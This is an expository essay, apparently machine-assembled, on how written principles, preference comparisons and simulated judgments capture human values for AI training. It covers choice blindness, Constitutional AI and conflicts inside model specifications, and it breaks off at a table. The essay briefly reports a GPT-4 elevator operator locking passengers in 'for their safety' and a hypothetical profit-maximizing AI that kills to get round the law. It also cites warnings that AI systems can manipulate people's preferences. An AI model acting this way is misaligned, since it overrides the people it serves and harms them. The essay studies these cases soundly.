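# How well written descriptions, preference comparisons and simulated human judgments capture human values for AI

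## What does it mean to capture someone's values for an AI system?

Value elicitation is any procedure that obtains from people a record of what they value. Economists and psychologists have practised it for decades, for instance to estimate what clean air is worth to the public. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) need it because a system that gives advice or carries out tasks has to favour some actions over others, and they want it to favour the ones people would want. The specification is the record they use to train or instruct the system. People can supply one by writing down their values or by choosing between pairs of options. Researchers can also build a model of a person and use it to simulate that person's judgments of many possible courses of events.

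Most of these systems are language models, programs that take in text and compute which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. A model produces whole replies by repeating that step. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, a computer adjusts these numbers over an enormous body of text until the model predicts well. The model can then continue a doctor's letter or a swindler's pitch about equally well, since both occur in the text and the training rewarded only prediction. Developers therefore refine the model in a second stage, called post-training. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on an international scientific assessment, they increasingly look to this stage for gains in ability as well. In a common form of post-training, the developer scores the model's replies and adjusts the numbers so that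 high-scoring replies become more likely. Training a model towards a specification means scoring its replies according to that specification.

Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, both publish specifications for their models. Anthropic trains its Claude models with a constitution, a written set of principles for training or guiding a model, and acknowledges in *Claude's Constitution* that the models may not always live up to it. OpenAI has the Model Spec, which *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as a target for training and evaluation. When OpenAI measured how far its models comply, the rates ranged from 72% for the older GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. A model can therefore fall short of a good specification. It can also follow a specification that gets people's values wrong. OpenAI has begun to seek public input on its rules, and *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes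 pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules, though the company concedes that these studies do not yet reflect broad perspectives.

### One question and three ways to record the answer

Suppose Ruth has a cancer that may kill her, and she asks an AI assistant about her chances. Of patients like her, say, 30% are alive after five years. Anthropic discusses a very similar case and notes that a person with a difficult diagnosis may want to explore it without hearing the odds, so the model may need to find out gently what she wants to know. To decide whether to open with the survival rate, the assistant needs some record of Ruth's values.

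She could give it a written description, a statement of values or principles in ordinary language. She types, "Be honest with me, but don't frighten me." Writing this one sentence takes little effort, and it covers every later conversation. But the honest number is frightening, and she didn't write which wish takes priority, so the description doesn't guide the AI where she needs help. Anthropic expects such gaps in its own constitution, which it thinks is likely to be unclear or even contradictory in certain cases.

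Or she could make a preference comparison, which means choosing the better of two options. Reply A opens with the 30%, while reply B first asks how much detail she wants. She picks B without having to explain why. Developers use thousands of such choices to train a reward model to score any reply (a later section has the formula), and then train the assistant to produce replies that score higher. But reply B was also shorter and warmer than reply A, and her choice doesn't show which of these differences made her prefer it. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) illustrates this problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* with a shopper who takes a can of anchovies off the shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may have misread the can while looking for tuna.

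The remaining approach uses a model of Ruth, which researchers build from what she has written and decided. They give the model histories, which are complete sequences of events, including what the AI did and what followed. In one history, the assistant gives the number, Ruth sleeps badly for a week, and then she declines a second round of chemotherapy and spends the spring at home with her daughter. In another, the assistant avoids the subject, she starts the second round full of hope, and she finds the number in a leaflet in June. The model rates the first history 7 and the second 3. Each rating is a simulated evaluation, a judgment made by a model of a person instead of by the person. The ratings serve as a utility function, a rule that assigns every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The assistant would pick the reply whose likely histories score best, which is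 roughly what the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed. The model can rate a million histories, while Ruth would tire after a few dozen, but the method depends on whether the model's ratings match hers.

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Suppose reply B is worth exactly 6 out of 10 to Ruth. On five different days she rates it 4, 7, 5, 8 and 6, which average to 6. Her mood pushed some ratings up and others down, and these errors cancelled out. This is random error, and averaging more ratings reduces it.

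If Ruth favors smooth prose and adds two points for it each time, her ratings become 6, 9, 7, 10 and 8, and the average is 8. An error that goes in the same direction every time is a systematic error, and a thousand more ratings would only make everyone more confident in the 8. If the systematic error is *b*, the variance of single ratings is *σ*², and the ratings are independent, then the average of *n* ratings has an expected squared error of *b*² + *σ*²/*n*. Collecting more ratings reduces only the second term. Here *b* and *σ*² are both 2, so the expected squared error is 4.4 with five ratings and 4.002 with a thousand.

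People usually, but not always, give the same answer when asked the same moral question again. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked 30 people in one study and 82 in another which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney, and repeated the same pairs in as many as ten sessions over two weeks. On pairs where nearly everyone agreed, participants in the larger study repeated their own answer about 99% of the time. On divisive pairs, participants in the two studies departed from their usual answer in roughly 10 to 18% of cases.

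Some of that wavering may not be error. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people over three to five sessions and fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session. The models matched each other less as time passed. Some participants came to weigh fewer features of the patients, while others shifted without any pattern. Fatigue or a change of mind could produce these shifts, and averaging a person's answers doesn't distinguish between the two. If Ruth wanted the number in March and no longer wants it in May, the average of her answers doesn't describe what she wanted in either month.

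### No independent reading

The arithmetic above cheated. It began from a true value of 6, and nobody can look that number up.

Two procedures for measuring preference often disagree about which option people prefer. The psychologist Paul Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, contrasts this with weighing, where a pan balance and a sliding scale agree on which of two stones is heavier. In one experiment he reviews, 67% of respondents chose the road safety programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other respondents saw the same two programmes with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make them equally attractive. Their figures implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives in only 4% of cases.

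Gamblers at a Las Vegas casino did something similar. The safe bet gave an 11 in 12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance to lose 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance to win 79 chips and otherwise lost 5. Both are worth nine chips on average. About half the gamblers chose each, yet 87% of those who chose the safe bet set a higher selling price for the long shot. Random errors would not be so one-sided, so at least one of the two procedures must be inaccurate, but the result doesn't show which. Slovic notes that "overpricing" the long shot describes only the direction of the gap and does not imply that the choice is the true preference. Similarly, an AI specification built from Ruth's ratings could still differ from one built from her choices, however much data went into each.

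In *The Construction of Preference*, a later book with the same title as the article, Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people often construct their preferences while answering, from whatever cues are at hand. On this view, Ruth has no settled attitude to the 30% that the right question would uncover. She forms one when somebody asks, and the wording of the question affects it.

The economist Charles Plott took the opposite view. As Sugden (2024) recounts in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, Plott's discovered preference hypothesis is that people have coherent underlying preferences, which unfamiliar tasks hide until incentives and experience bring them out. *Preference Discovery*, a paper that builds an economic theory on Plott's idea, cites experiments in which errors and biases often shrink with repeated choice, and Slovic himself reports two market experiments that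 eliminated the casino pattern. Those markets used repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, however, and people who lose money by being inconsistent may learn to be consistent without discovering anything about themselves. Plott and David Grether had also tried to eliminate the pattern by controlling for thirteen possible flaws in the psychologists' work, but it persisted. Sugden and his colleagues likewise found that departures from standard rational choice often persisted after repeated, paid practice.

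The views that preferences are constructed and that they are inherent are closer than they sound. *Preference construction and preference stability*, a reply to a critic who had argued for "inherent" preferences, maintains that constructed preferences can be stable. Someone may construct the same answer each time from the same considerations, so the 99% agreement on easy kidney cases fits either view. Hard cases matter more for an AI system, and Plott's best evidence is of little use there because people don't get twenty practice rounds at hearing a prognosis. For rare and momentous questions, it seems safer to assume that asking the question shapes the answer.

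That gives whoever asks a good deal of power. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its behaviour. The paper reports that changing only the question can shift the preferences people give, though the effect varies by task, and recommends this as a way to get choices that fit the algorithm's assumptions. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that if interaction with an AI helps form what people want, a measure of satisfied preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects people's wishes from one that moulds those wishes until they comply. Ruth's assistant is in the same position as a physician informing a patient. Slovic cites a philosopher, MacLean, who argued that the physician is helping to construct the patient's preferences, and ought to do so consciously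 and without dominating her.

### Standards for judging a method

Researchers cannot read Ruth's values directly, so they can only test a specification indirectly. One test is predictive fidelity, or how well the specification predicts a person's decisions in cases that its builders did not use. They could build a record from 80 of Ruth's choices and check it against 20 more. But a person's decisions can differ from their values. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) distinguishes the preferences that people reveal in their choices from the ones they would have if rational and informed, and cites a long literature on the gap between what people say they prefer and what they do. Ruth may look up survival tables at two in the morning and regret it every time. If the record predicted this perfectly, an assistant that followed it would give her the tables.

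Endorsement, which means that a person examines a specification and accepts that it states their values, partly addresses this. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman defended a version of it in emails that Sugden published. He wrote that people give inconsistent answers but can sometimes say which answer better expresses their "true self". In informal trials, he asked people whether they would buy a new theatre ticket after losing the first, and whether they would buy one after losing the same sum in cash. People who got the ticket question first often changed their answer from no to yes after hearing the cash question, while those who got the cash question first stayed with yes. But when he showed people their conflicting answers to a problem worded once as lives saved and once as lives lost, they were dumbfounded and could not choose between them. So even on Kahneman's account, endorsement resolves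 only some conflicts. Sugden doubts that people have a true self of this kind.

Stability means that the record stays the same when someone repeats the question or gives the person time to think. Some stability is necessary, but it proves little by itself, since the Ruth with a weakness for smooth prose would average 8 every time. Unstable judgments are also harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues found error rates 5 to 16% higher for their least stable participants than for the stable ones.

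Capturing someone's values also requires covering cases that nobody foresaw. De Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalization problem. He has never had to run from a scorpion in his bedroom, so his behaviour doesn't show that he wants none there. Statistics can fill some gaps, as when Spotify predicts that a listener will like a band she has never heard. But they work badly for highly personal situations, and there is no data on events without precedent. The problem grows with the power of the system, because an AI that can affect more outcomes needs a correct view of more of them.

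His solution is to infer values from other values. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that this person wants no scorpions either, because the cousin presumably wants to stay healthy. People value many things for what they lead to, and de Font-Reaulx writes the value of an outcome *o* as

V(*o*) = r(*o*) + Σ Impact(*o*, *x*ᵢ)

where r(*o*) is what *o* is worth in itself and each Impact term is the difference that *o* makes, by the person's own beliefs, to the expected value of some further outcome *x*ᵢ. Take invented numbers. Miriam rates having the flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and she believes that a vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 5%. The vaccine is then worth 15 to her, though nobody asked her about vaccines. If she thinks she is immune anyway, it is worth nothing. A plain utility function can hold both of her values but has no place for the link between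 them, and the link is what supports the inference. In the same way, Ruth's wish to be well enough for a wedding in June, together with her belief that chemotherapy would keep her in bed, is a reason to think she would want the odds before deciding.

This is a good argument, but it does not cover what people value for its own sake, because r(*o*) does not follow from anything else. The inference also carries over people's mistakes. De Font-Reaulx asks whether an AI should help a man to smoke if he values smoking only because he falsely believes it is harmless, and leaves the question open. De Font-Reaulx also treats a value as a psychological fact about how someone would judge an outcome on encountering it. If Slovic is right, that judgment may vary with how the outcome is presented, and the inference will start from whichever judgment the method happened to record.

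The last standard is whether a record stays accurate when a system optimises hard against it, that is, searches widely for whatever scores highest. Suppose there are 1,000 possible replies to Ruth. The record correctly scores 999 of them at 8 or below, but gives a 9 to one that deserves a 4, perhaps a warm promise that she will recover. A system that picks the top score will choose that reply every time, even though someone checking replies at random would find it only once in a thousand tries. High predictive fidelity on ordinary replies doesn't prevent this, because a test on 20 or even 200 of them would probably miss the reply the system selects.

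## Can people write down what they value?

Ruth wrote "Be honest with me, but don't frighten me" in ten seconds, and with a free afternoon she could surely write a better description of what she values. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) doubts that anyone could describe their values well enough to guide a powerful AI. He calls trying to capture human values in written rules or laws "probably hopeless" and wants the AI to learn them statistically instead.

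Hibbard's main reason is that how people value things is too complex to reduce to rules. Quick intuitions can differ from the values a person reaches by thinking slowly, and recent experience can sway their answers. Rules are also ambiguous, so someone has to settle unclear cases one at a time, as judges do with laws. He doubts that judges would represent everyone fairly, and an AI that compares huge numbers of possible futures would raise far more unclear cases than judges could hear.

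He imagines a corporation whose AI understands its customers' friendships and business dealings in more detail than any human can follow. The chief executive gives up and tells it to maximize profits. Most people given this instruction would balance it against norms such as "do not kill" and "do not steal". The AI treats killing only as a legal risk to profits, so it kills if it finds a way around the law.

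Hibbard draws on Muehlhauser and Helm's *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), which describes a genie that will enforce whatever moral principles it is given, with great precision and throughout the universe. If two principles conflict, the genie has to break one. A single principle can also conflict with itself, since "never harm humans" gives no guidance when every available action, including doing nothing, harms someone.

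Moral philosophers have many cases in which people accept a principle but reject what follows from it. Muehlhauser and Helm mention a man who has promised to meet a friend for lunch and passes a car crash on the way. If he must always keep his promises, he should leave the victim to die. Likewise, someone who thinks that only pleasure matters should agree to spend her life plugged into a machine that stimulates it. These thought experiments don't measure how many people react in the expected way. But the lunch case hardly needs a survey, because almost nobody who writes "keep your promises" means it to cover the crash or would think to write the exception.

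### The lesson from machine translation

Hibbard also argues by analogy with machine translation. Programs that used rules written by expert linguists were not very accurate, because language has too many special cases for anyone to list. Programs that learned from large samples of human language did better. Hibbard expects learning to work better than written rules for values too, partly because people express their values in language.

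The comparison is partly right, because Ruth may be able to judge a reply without being able to state the rules she follows, just as a bilingual speaker can translate a sentence without being able to explain how.

But the old translation programs had little except their rules. Without a rule for it, a program could not work out that a "bank" beside a river is not a financial institution. Today's language models learned language by roughly the statistical route that Hibbard favoured, and they use that background to interpret whatever people write for them. Ruth's sentence is more like a note to a human translator than a grammar of French. The note might ask for an informal tone and for place names to be left alone, but the translator already knows French.

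The profit example has the same weakness, because it works only if the AI lacks the background that a human manager would have. Muehlhauser and Helm state this assumption and call it literalness, meaning that their genie recognises only precise specifications and has no common sense. That was a reasonable worry in 2012, but it is a poor description of a model trained on many pages in which people condemn theft. Such a model could still ignore the norm against theft, or read an instruction differently from the person who wrote it. The next section discusses how much the model has to interpret.

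So the failure of linguistic rules supports only the conclusion that a written description can't fully specify someone's values and the reader has to supply the rest. It doesn't show that written values must fail. A model's background knowledge is mostly about people in general. It may include the fact that patients differ in how much they want to hear, but it won't include how Ruth weighs honesty against fear.

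One problem with Hibbard's remedy is that a program that learns from people's conduct will also learn their mistakes. Human translators have produced many texts in two languages, and a bilingual reader can spot a bad translation, but nobody has a comparable archive of correct value judgments. Muehlhauser and Helm, whom Hibbard cites, think it unsafe for a powerful AI to learn ethics from examples. They repeat an old story about an army that trained a program to find tanks in photographs of a forest. The program did well, but it had learned to detect shadows, because all the tank pictures were taken on a sunny day and all the others on a cloudy one. Muehlhauser and Helm would rather base an AI on the values people would have if they knew more and had reflected, but nobody has managed to write those down either.

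### How well people know their own reasons

To write a good principle, Ruth has to know what influences her judgments. In an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. According to *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), they preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position, and they explained their choices by supposed differences between the stockings.

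Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to explain choices they had not made. In their 2005 experiment, 120 students looked at pairs of photographs of women and picked the more attractive face, according to the textbook chapter *Thinking and Intelligence*. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but in three of 15 trials used a card trick to swap in the other one. One student who had picked a solemn-faced woman explained, "I like her smile". The students noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and 70% remained unnoticed even after the experiment, according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, a later study with younger participants. Psychologists call this effect choice blindness.

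People might hold their moral views more firmly than their preferences for faces. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, recruited 160 people walking through a park and had them rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Half the participants rated general principles, such as whether a society should put its citizens' welfare above their personal integrity. The others rated statements about current disputes, such as government surveillance of e-mail. When participants turned back to the first page, a paper slip had come off, exposing reversed versions of two statements beside the original ratings. Someone who had agreed that the state should forbid mass surveillance now appeared to have agreed that it should permit it.

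Participants corrected 47% of these reversals, including some that they mentioned only afterwards. However, 69% of participants missed at least one, and 53% argued for the opposite of their original view so clearly that three independent raters all read it that way. Participants were no better at catching reversals of general principles than of positions on current disputes, so stating a value broadly does not seem to make people hold it more securely. When the raters guessed a participant's rating from the explanation alone, their guesses correlated 0.59 with the rating on genuine answers and 0.71 with the false rating on reversed ones. A fluent justification is therefore weak evidence that the speaker held the view beforehand.

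*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) describes how the group then tried the trick on voters during the 2010 Swedish election campaign. They altered 113 people's answers on issues that divided the left and right coalitions. Participants corrected 22% of the altered answers that they had to explain. The experimenter then added up each person's answers, and 92% accepted a total that put them in the wrong camp. This weakens endorsement as a test, since people can accept a false record of their views as their own.

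Participants whose answers had been altered shifted their voting intentions by an average of 16 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 2 points in a group whose answers were left unchanged. The paper reports that 48% were willing to consider changing coalition, but this includes 12% who were undecided throughout. Some of the shift may have been brief. *Depolarizing American voters*, a later study, found that false feedback made people see themselves as more open to competing candidates "at least momentarily".

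Wu found choice blindness in the kind of work that produces training data for AI. Fifty people picked the better of two AI answers and then justified their choice. In 200 cases, the page showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen, and they missed 91% of these swaps. One participant chose an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus, then praised the other answer as specific and accurate, although it described Lucifer as a planet.

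### Invented reasons and real values

None of this shows that people lack values. Someone can steadily prefer one face to another without knowing why. People in the park survey noticed more reversals on statements they had rated strongly, although they still missed 31% of reversals on statements they had rated at the very ends of the scale. Some of Wu's participants who missed a swap gave reasons that fitted their original answer, so they seem to have kept some memory of it.

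Votes proved much harder to shift in Argentina. Before the 2015 presidential election, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues repeated the Swedish study with 56 people face to face and ran a similar one with 3,106 people online (*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, 2017). Participants missed 60% of the altered answers in person and 55% online, though the online version moved answers only just past the midpoint. Yet nobody in the face-to-face group who had named a candidate switched. Online, 5% of people with altered answers changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of those with unaltered answers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People were also less confident in altered answers, even when they did not ask to change them. In Sweden, about half of those who did not shift after seeing the false total cited their ideological identity or their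 past votes, which the experimenters had not altered.

People may also notice a swap and keep quiet. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) had 41 people in one experiment and 23 in another choose between photographs while a device tracked their pupils, which widen with surprise. Their pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not they reported the swap, and they had noticed more swaps than they mentioned. The researchers call this conclusive, which seems too strong, because only 11 people in the first experiment had any swaps they didn't report either at the time or later, and people's pupils can widen without them knowing why. But in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) also found that people report more swaps when the experimenter seems less reliable, so some people in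 the older studies probably kept quiet out of trust or politeness.

If so, people know their own preferences better than the 13% figure indicates. Wu points out that this matters less for the recorded data, because a false answer that someone notices and lets pass is recorded just as it would be if they had never noticed it.

The reply is also a weaker defense of written descriptions than of values. Ruth's choice of a response can reflect a real value that she can't explain. To write a principle, though, she has to say what matters to her in general, and she will work that out partly by asking herself why she chose as she did. If she gets the reason wrong, she will describe the value incorrectly even though she still holds it.

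However, a person's mistaken explanation of a choice is sometimes a better guide to their values than the real cause. A shopper may say she chose her stockings for their quality when she actually chose them because they hung on the right. She would still want an assistant to choose her stockings by quality rather than position.

### From stated values to conduct

Hall and colleagues note that psychologists have long tried to close the gap between the values people write down and how they act. Economists have often dismissed stated preferences altogether and looked at what people buy instead.

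Election polls are evidence that people's statements can predict what they do. Before the American presidential election of 2012, professional pollsters generally predicted the outcome well, according to Hall and colleagues, though they underestimated Barack Obama's winning margin. But voting is about the easiest behavior to predict from statements, because a voting intention concerns one act on a known date, and in a national total one voter's change of mind can cancel another's. Ruth's principle, "Be honest with me", covers no particular act, and an assistant has to predict her own decisions rather than the average patient's. Her principle probably predicts those decisions less well than her voting intention predicts her vote. A later section compares how well written statements and other records predict decisions.

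When people's stated values conflict with their behavior, the statement isn't always wrong. Muehlhauser and Helm describe Mary, who wants cake but wishes she didn't. In a written description, Mary can tell an assistant not to bring her any. This is an advantage of writing, because what people buy may never show what they wish they wanted.

### Counting what a list leaves open

Suppose Ruth knows her principles perfectly and writes down three of them: be honest with me, don't frighten me, and leave the decisions to me. Each principle can favour or oppose a given action, such as opening with the 30% survival rate, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible combinations. The principles agree in two of these, when all three favour the action or all three oppose it. In the other six they conflict, and her list gives no way to resolve the conflict.

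When each of *n* principles favours one of two options, there are 2ⁿ possible patterns, and the principles conflict in 2ⁿ − 2 of them. A list of ten principles has 1,024 patterns and doesn't settle the 1,022 that are conflicts. Someone who keeps adding principles to make her values clearer also adds ways for them to conflict.

This count understates how much the list settles, because many principles have no bearing on many actions. If each principle can also be neutral, three of them give 27 patterns. The list settles the 14 in which at least one principle applies and all those that apply agree. Ten principles give 59,049 patterns, and the list settles 2,046, or about 3.5%. Some patterns are also more common than others. When Ruth asks where to park at the hospital, her three principles are unlikely to clash. A short list may settle most of the questions an assistant gets in a day, but not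 those about the prognosis.

If she ranked her principles with honesty first, the assistant would choose the most honest option and use the next principle only to break ties. The smallest gain in honesty would then outweigh any amount of fear, so the assistant should wake her at three in the morning to correct the survival rate from 30% to 29.8%.

Weights avoid this problem. If honesty counts 3 and each of the others counts 2, honesty outweighs either of them alone but not both together. The assistant can also scale each weight by how much is at stake. Hibbard prefers utility functions to rules partly for this reason, since assigning a number to every outcome resolves conflicts that rules leave unresolved. But Ruth would have to supply the weights, and they may change. Honesty about her chances probably matters more to her on the day she decides about chemotherapy than on the day of the wedding.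 If she writes a separate set of weights for each kind of day, she is listing special cases, as the linguists did.

### Errors that writers share

A developer who collects many written descriptions can average out their random mistakes, but not the omissions that most of them share. If a thousand people write down their principles, most may include keeping promises, but hardly any will add an exception for stopping to help at a car crash, because nearly everyone finds it too obvious to mention. Most will also leave out how much weight each principle should get, since it is easy to write that honesty and kindness both matter but hard to say how to trade one off against the other.

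People also write down their values with an audience in mind. Ruth may ask for honesty because a brave patient is supposed to want it, when she would rather not know. Marchant and colleagues found that people correct an experimenter more readily when he seems unreliable, which suggests that answers depend on who is asking, though their finding concerns swapped choices, not written principles. In a list of values, people would presumably overstate courage and generosity and understate comfort and status. Collecting a thousand lists would not remove this bias, because each list would contain it.

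And people can write only about situations they have imagined. Suppose the assistant could use Ruth's letters and recordings to build a talking likeness of her for her daughter to consult after Ruth's death. The likeness might comfort her daughter or cause her lasting distress. Ruth wrote her two instructions with a survival rate in mind and never considered this possibility.

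## How much does a written description leave to the AI that reads it?

If Ruth's daughter asked an assistant to build the likeness, the assistant would have to work out what "be honest with me" means for a program that speaks in her mother's voice. Ruth's sentence allows several answers, and the developer's training would guide which one the assistant chose.

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) show how strange an AI's choice of interpretation can be. They told GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, that it was operating an elevator under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. A passenger told the model that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple later got in and insisted on going to the lobby, the model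 locked them in to keep them safe. It then let them out under the same law, reasoning that confining them any longer might do more harm than good.

### From a text to a trained model

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, is a procedure for training a model using a list of principles, called a constitution. As He and colleagues describe it, developers start with a model trained to follow any instruction, including harmful ones. They give it harmful requests and collect its answers. A copy of the model criticises each answer against one principle, chosen at random from the constitution, and the original model rewrites the answer to address the criticism. After several rounds, each with a new random principle, the developers train a new model on the rewritten answers and some ordinary helpful ones.

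In the second phase, an AI makes the preference comparisons instead of people. The new model writes pairs of answers, and a judge model picks the answer in each pair that better fits a randomly drawn principle. The developers then use these picks to train the model further. One original principle was to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person" would more likely give. People wrote that principle, but the judge model decided what such a person would say in each case.

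The original constitution was an ad hoc list for research. The current one dates from January 2026, and researchers have divided it into 211 tenets (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*). The paper lists Constitutional AI and human feedback among the techniques that developers use to train models to follow such documents, which include OpenAI's Model Spec (latest version August 2026). Developers can also put a description of a value into a model's instructions, have the model answer thousands of prompts in line with it, filter the answers, and train a second model on only the prompts and answers. The second model learns to give such answers without being shown the description. Some researchers now first train the model on invented documents about an AI that follows the specification.

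In most of these methods, a model uses the written description to write or grade training examples, so the next model learns the first model's interpretation of it.

### One sentence, several readings

He et al. give the rule "minimize harm" as an example. A judge model could count only physical harm, or also emotional harm and damage to someone's reputation. Opening with the 30% survival rate does Ruth no harm on the narrow reading, but it may on the broad one. A judge that switches unpredictably between the two readings adds only random error. But if it always reads "harm" broadly, the trained assistant will learn to withhold the survival rate from every patient like Ruth. This kind of systematic error can occur even when the rule is carefully worded.

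To see how often models interpret the same rule differently, He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published in 2023. Five openly available models judged whether replies in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of conversations. All five models tended to read rules broadly, although most of them read a few rules narrowly, including one about avoiding toxicity and racism.

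These figures may overstate the disagreement in real training. Anthropic had worded its rules as comparisons, such as asking which response "most supports" freedom, and the researchers turned them into absolute requirements. A judge has no clear basis for deciding whether a soup recipe shows a desire solely for humanity's benefit. Choosing which of two recipes fits the rule better is a different task and might be easier.

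Courts have dealt with this problem for centuries, and He and colleagues borrowed two of their remedies. One is to specify how the text should be interpreted. Textualist judges stick closely to the words of a law, while purposivists ask what the law was for. The researchers had the five models apply twelve such strategies, one at a time, to the five most disputed rules. On each rule, the models disagreed most, or nearly most, when they were given no strategy. But for the rule about humanity's benefit, only a few of the strategies helped.

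The other remedy is to rewrite the rule. Here the researchers had one model apply all twelve strategies in turn, as if it were twelve interpreters, and measured disagreement by the entropy of the verdicts,

H = −Σ p(*y*) log₂ p(*y*)

where p(*y*) is the share of interpreters who reach verdict *y*. With two possible verdicts, H is 0 when all twelve agree, 0.41 when one dissents, and 1 when they split six to six. Another model then revised five disputed rules to bring H down. On 5,000 fresh conversations, the originals had averaged between 0.27 and 0.41, and the best revisions all averaged below 0.1.

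One original rule required a reply to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The revised rule requires only that a reply not "promote or condone" them. A soup recipe breaks the original rule if the rule is read literally, because the recipe doesn't oppose anything, but it satisfies the revised rule on any reading. The interpreters agree more on the revised rule because it requires less. Most of the seven people who checked the revisions saw no substantial change in meaning, but a model trained on the new wording would have less reason to speak up against torture. He and colleagues concede that consistent judgments may still differ from what a rule's author intended.

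### When principles conflict

The previous section counted how often a list of principles could conflict in theory. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for actual conflicts. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had three AI models write requests that forced a trade-off between the values in each pair. In one request, a user has 30 minutes before a board meeting and wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve the company's IT costs. The researchers also made versions in which the user clearly favoured one of the values.

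This produced over 410,000 scenarios, which the researchers narrowed to about 300,000 varied ones. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them, and another model scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). In more than 70,000 scenarios, the scores differed substantially across most of the models.

That doesn't show that any particular document is unclear, because these companies don't all train on the same one. Better evidence comes from five OpenAI models that share the Model Spec. Three AI judges, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, voted on whether the models' answers complied with it. In a random sample of the scenarios, all five models complied in 76% and all five failed in 1.1%. In scenarios where the models disagreed sharply with one another, all five complied in only 18% and all five failed in 5.1%.

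Zhang and colleagues argue that when five models give quite different answers and all of them break the rules, the rules probably leave no good answer. For instance, a user may ask for information that could be dangerous but is also useful in research. Refusing breaks the principle "assume best intentions", and answering breaks the safety restrictions. This explanation is plausible, but the models could also have failed for reasons unrelated to the rules. And since the researchers built the scenarios to provoke conflict, the rates don't show how often the Model Spec fails in ordinary use.

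The three judges often disagreed with one another. On average, a pair of them gave the same verdict about 72% of the time. Judges who flagged answers at random, at the same overall rates, would have agreed about 52% of the time. The three were therefore less than halfway from chance to full agreement. In one scenario, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. OpenAI's o3 judged the response compliant because nothing in it was false, but Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out two well-established theories violated the requirement of factual accuracy.

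Such differences can change the result of an audit. Among the scenarios with the most disagreement, all five models failed in 9.7% of cases if a majority of judges had to object, and in 49.4% if one objection was enough. The compliance rates of 72 to 89% that OpenAI reported for its own models also depend on how a person or model read the rules.

*SpecEval*, a framework for automated audits, proposes as a minimum standard that a model should satisfy its developer's specification when another of that developer's models is the judge. It splits the specification into separate statements, generates prompts aimed at each one, and has models judge the replies. A failure is embarrassing for the developer, which cannot blame an outsider's reading. Passing is weaker evidence, since the model and its judge may have learned the same misreading from the same company. The public still needs some evidence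 of this kind because, as GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* points out, a developer could respond to public criticism by changing the document without changing the model.

### Principles as voters

Constitutional AI draws its principles at random and merges thousands of judgments into one tendency to favour some answers over others. If Ruth's principles went through this process, the weight of each one would depend partly on which pairs of answers happened to be in the data. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, study this merging by treating each principle as a voter who ranks the answers. They ask for a modest guarantee called Pareto optimality, which means that if one answer is better than another on every principle, it should get the higher reward.

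Standard training doesn't guarantee this. It looks for the reward function r that minimises a total loss, and each time a principle ranks *b* above *a*, that comparison adds

log(1 + e^(r(*a*) − r(*b*)))

to the total. The term is large when r puts the two answers in the wrong order, and it shrinks as *b* pulls ahead. Ge and colleagues found in 2024 that the reward function with the lowest total can still reverse a unanimous ranking.

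Their counterexample applies to Ruth's case. Suppose *x* measures how many statistics a reply contains and *y* measures how clearly it explains them. The reply's honesty is *x* + *y*, and its gentleness is −*x*.

| Reply | *x* | *y* | Honesty | Gentleness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

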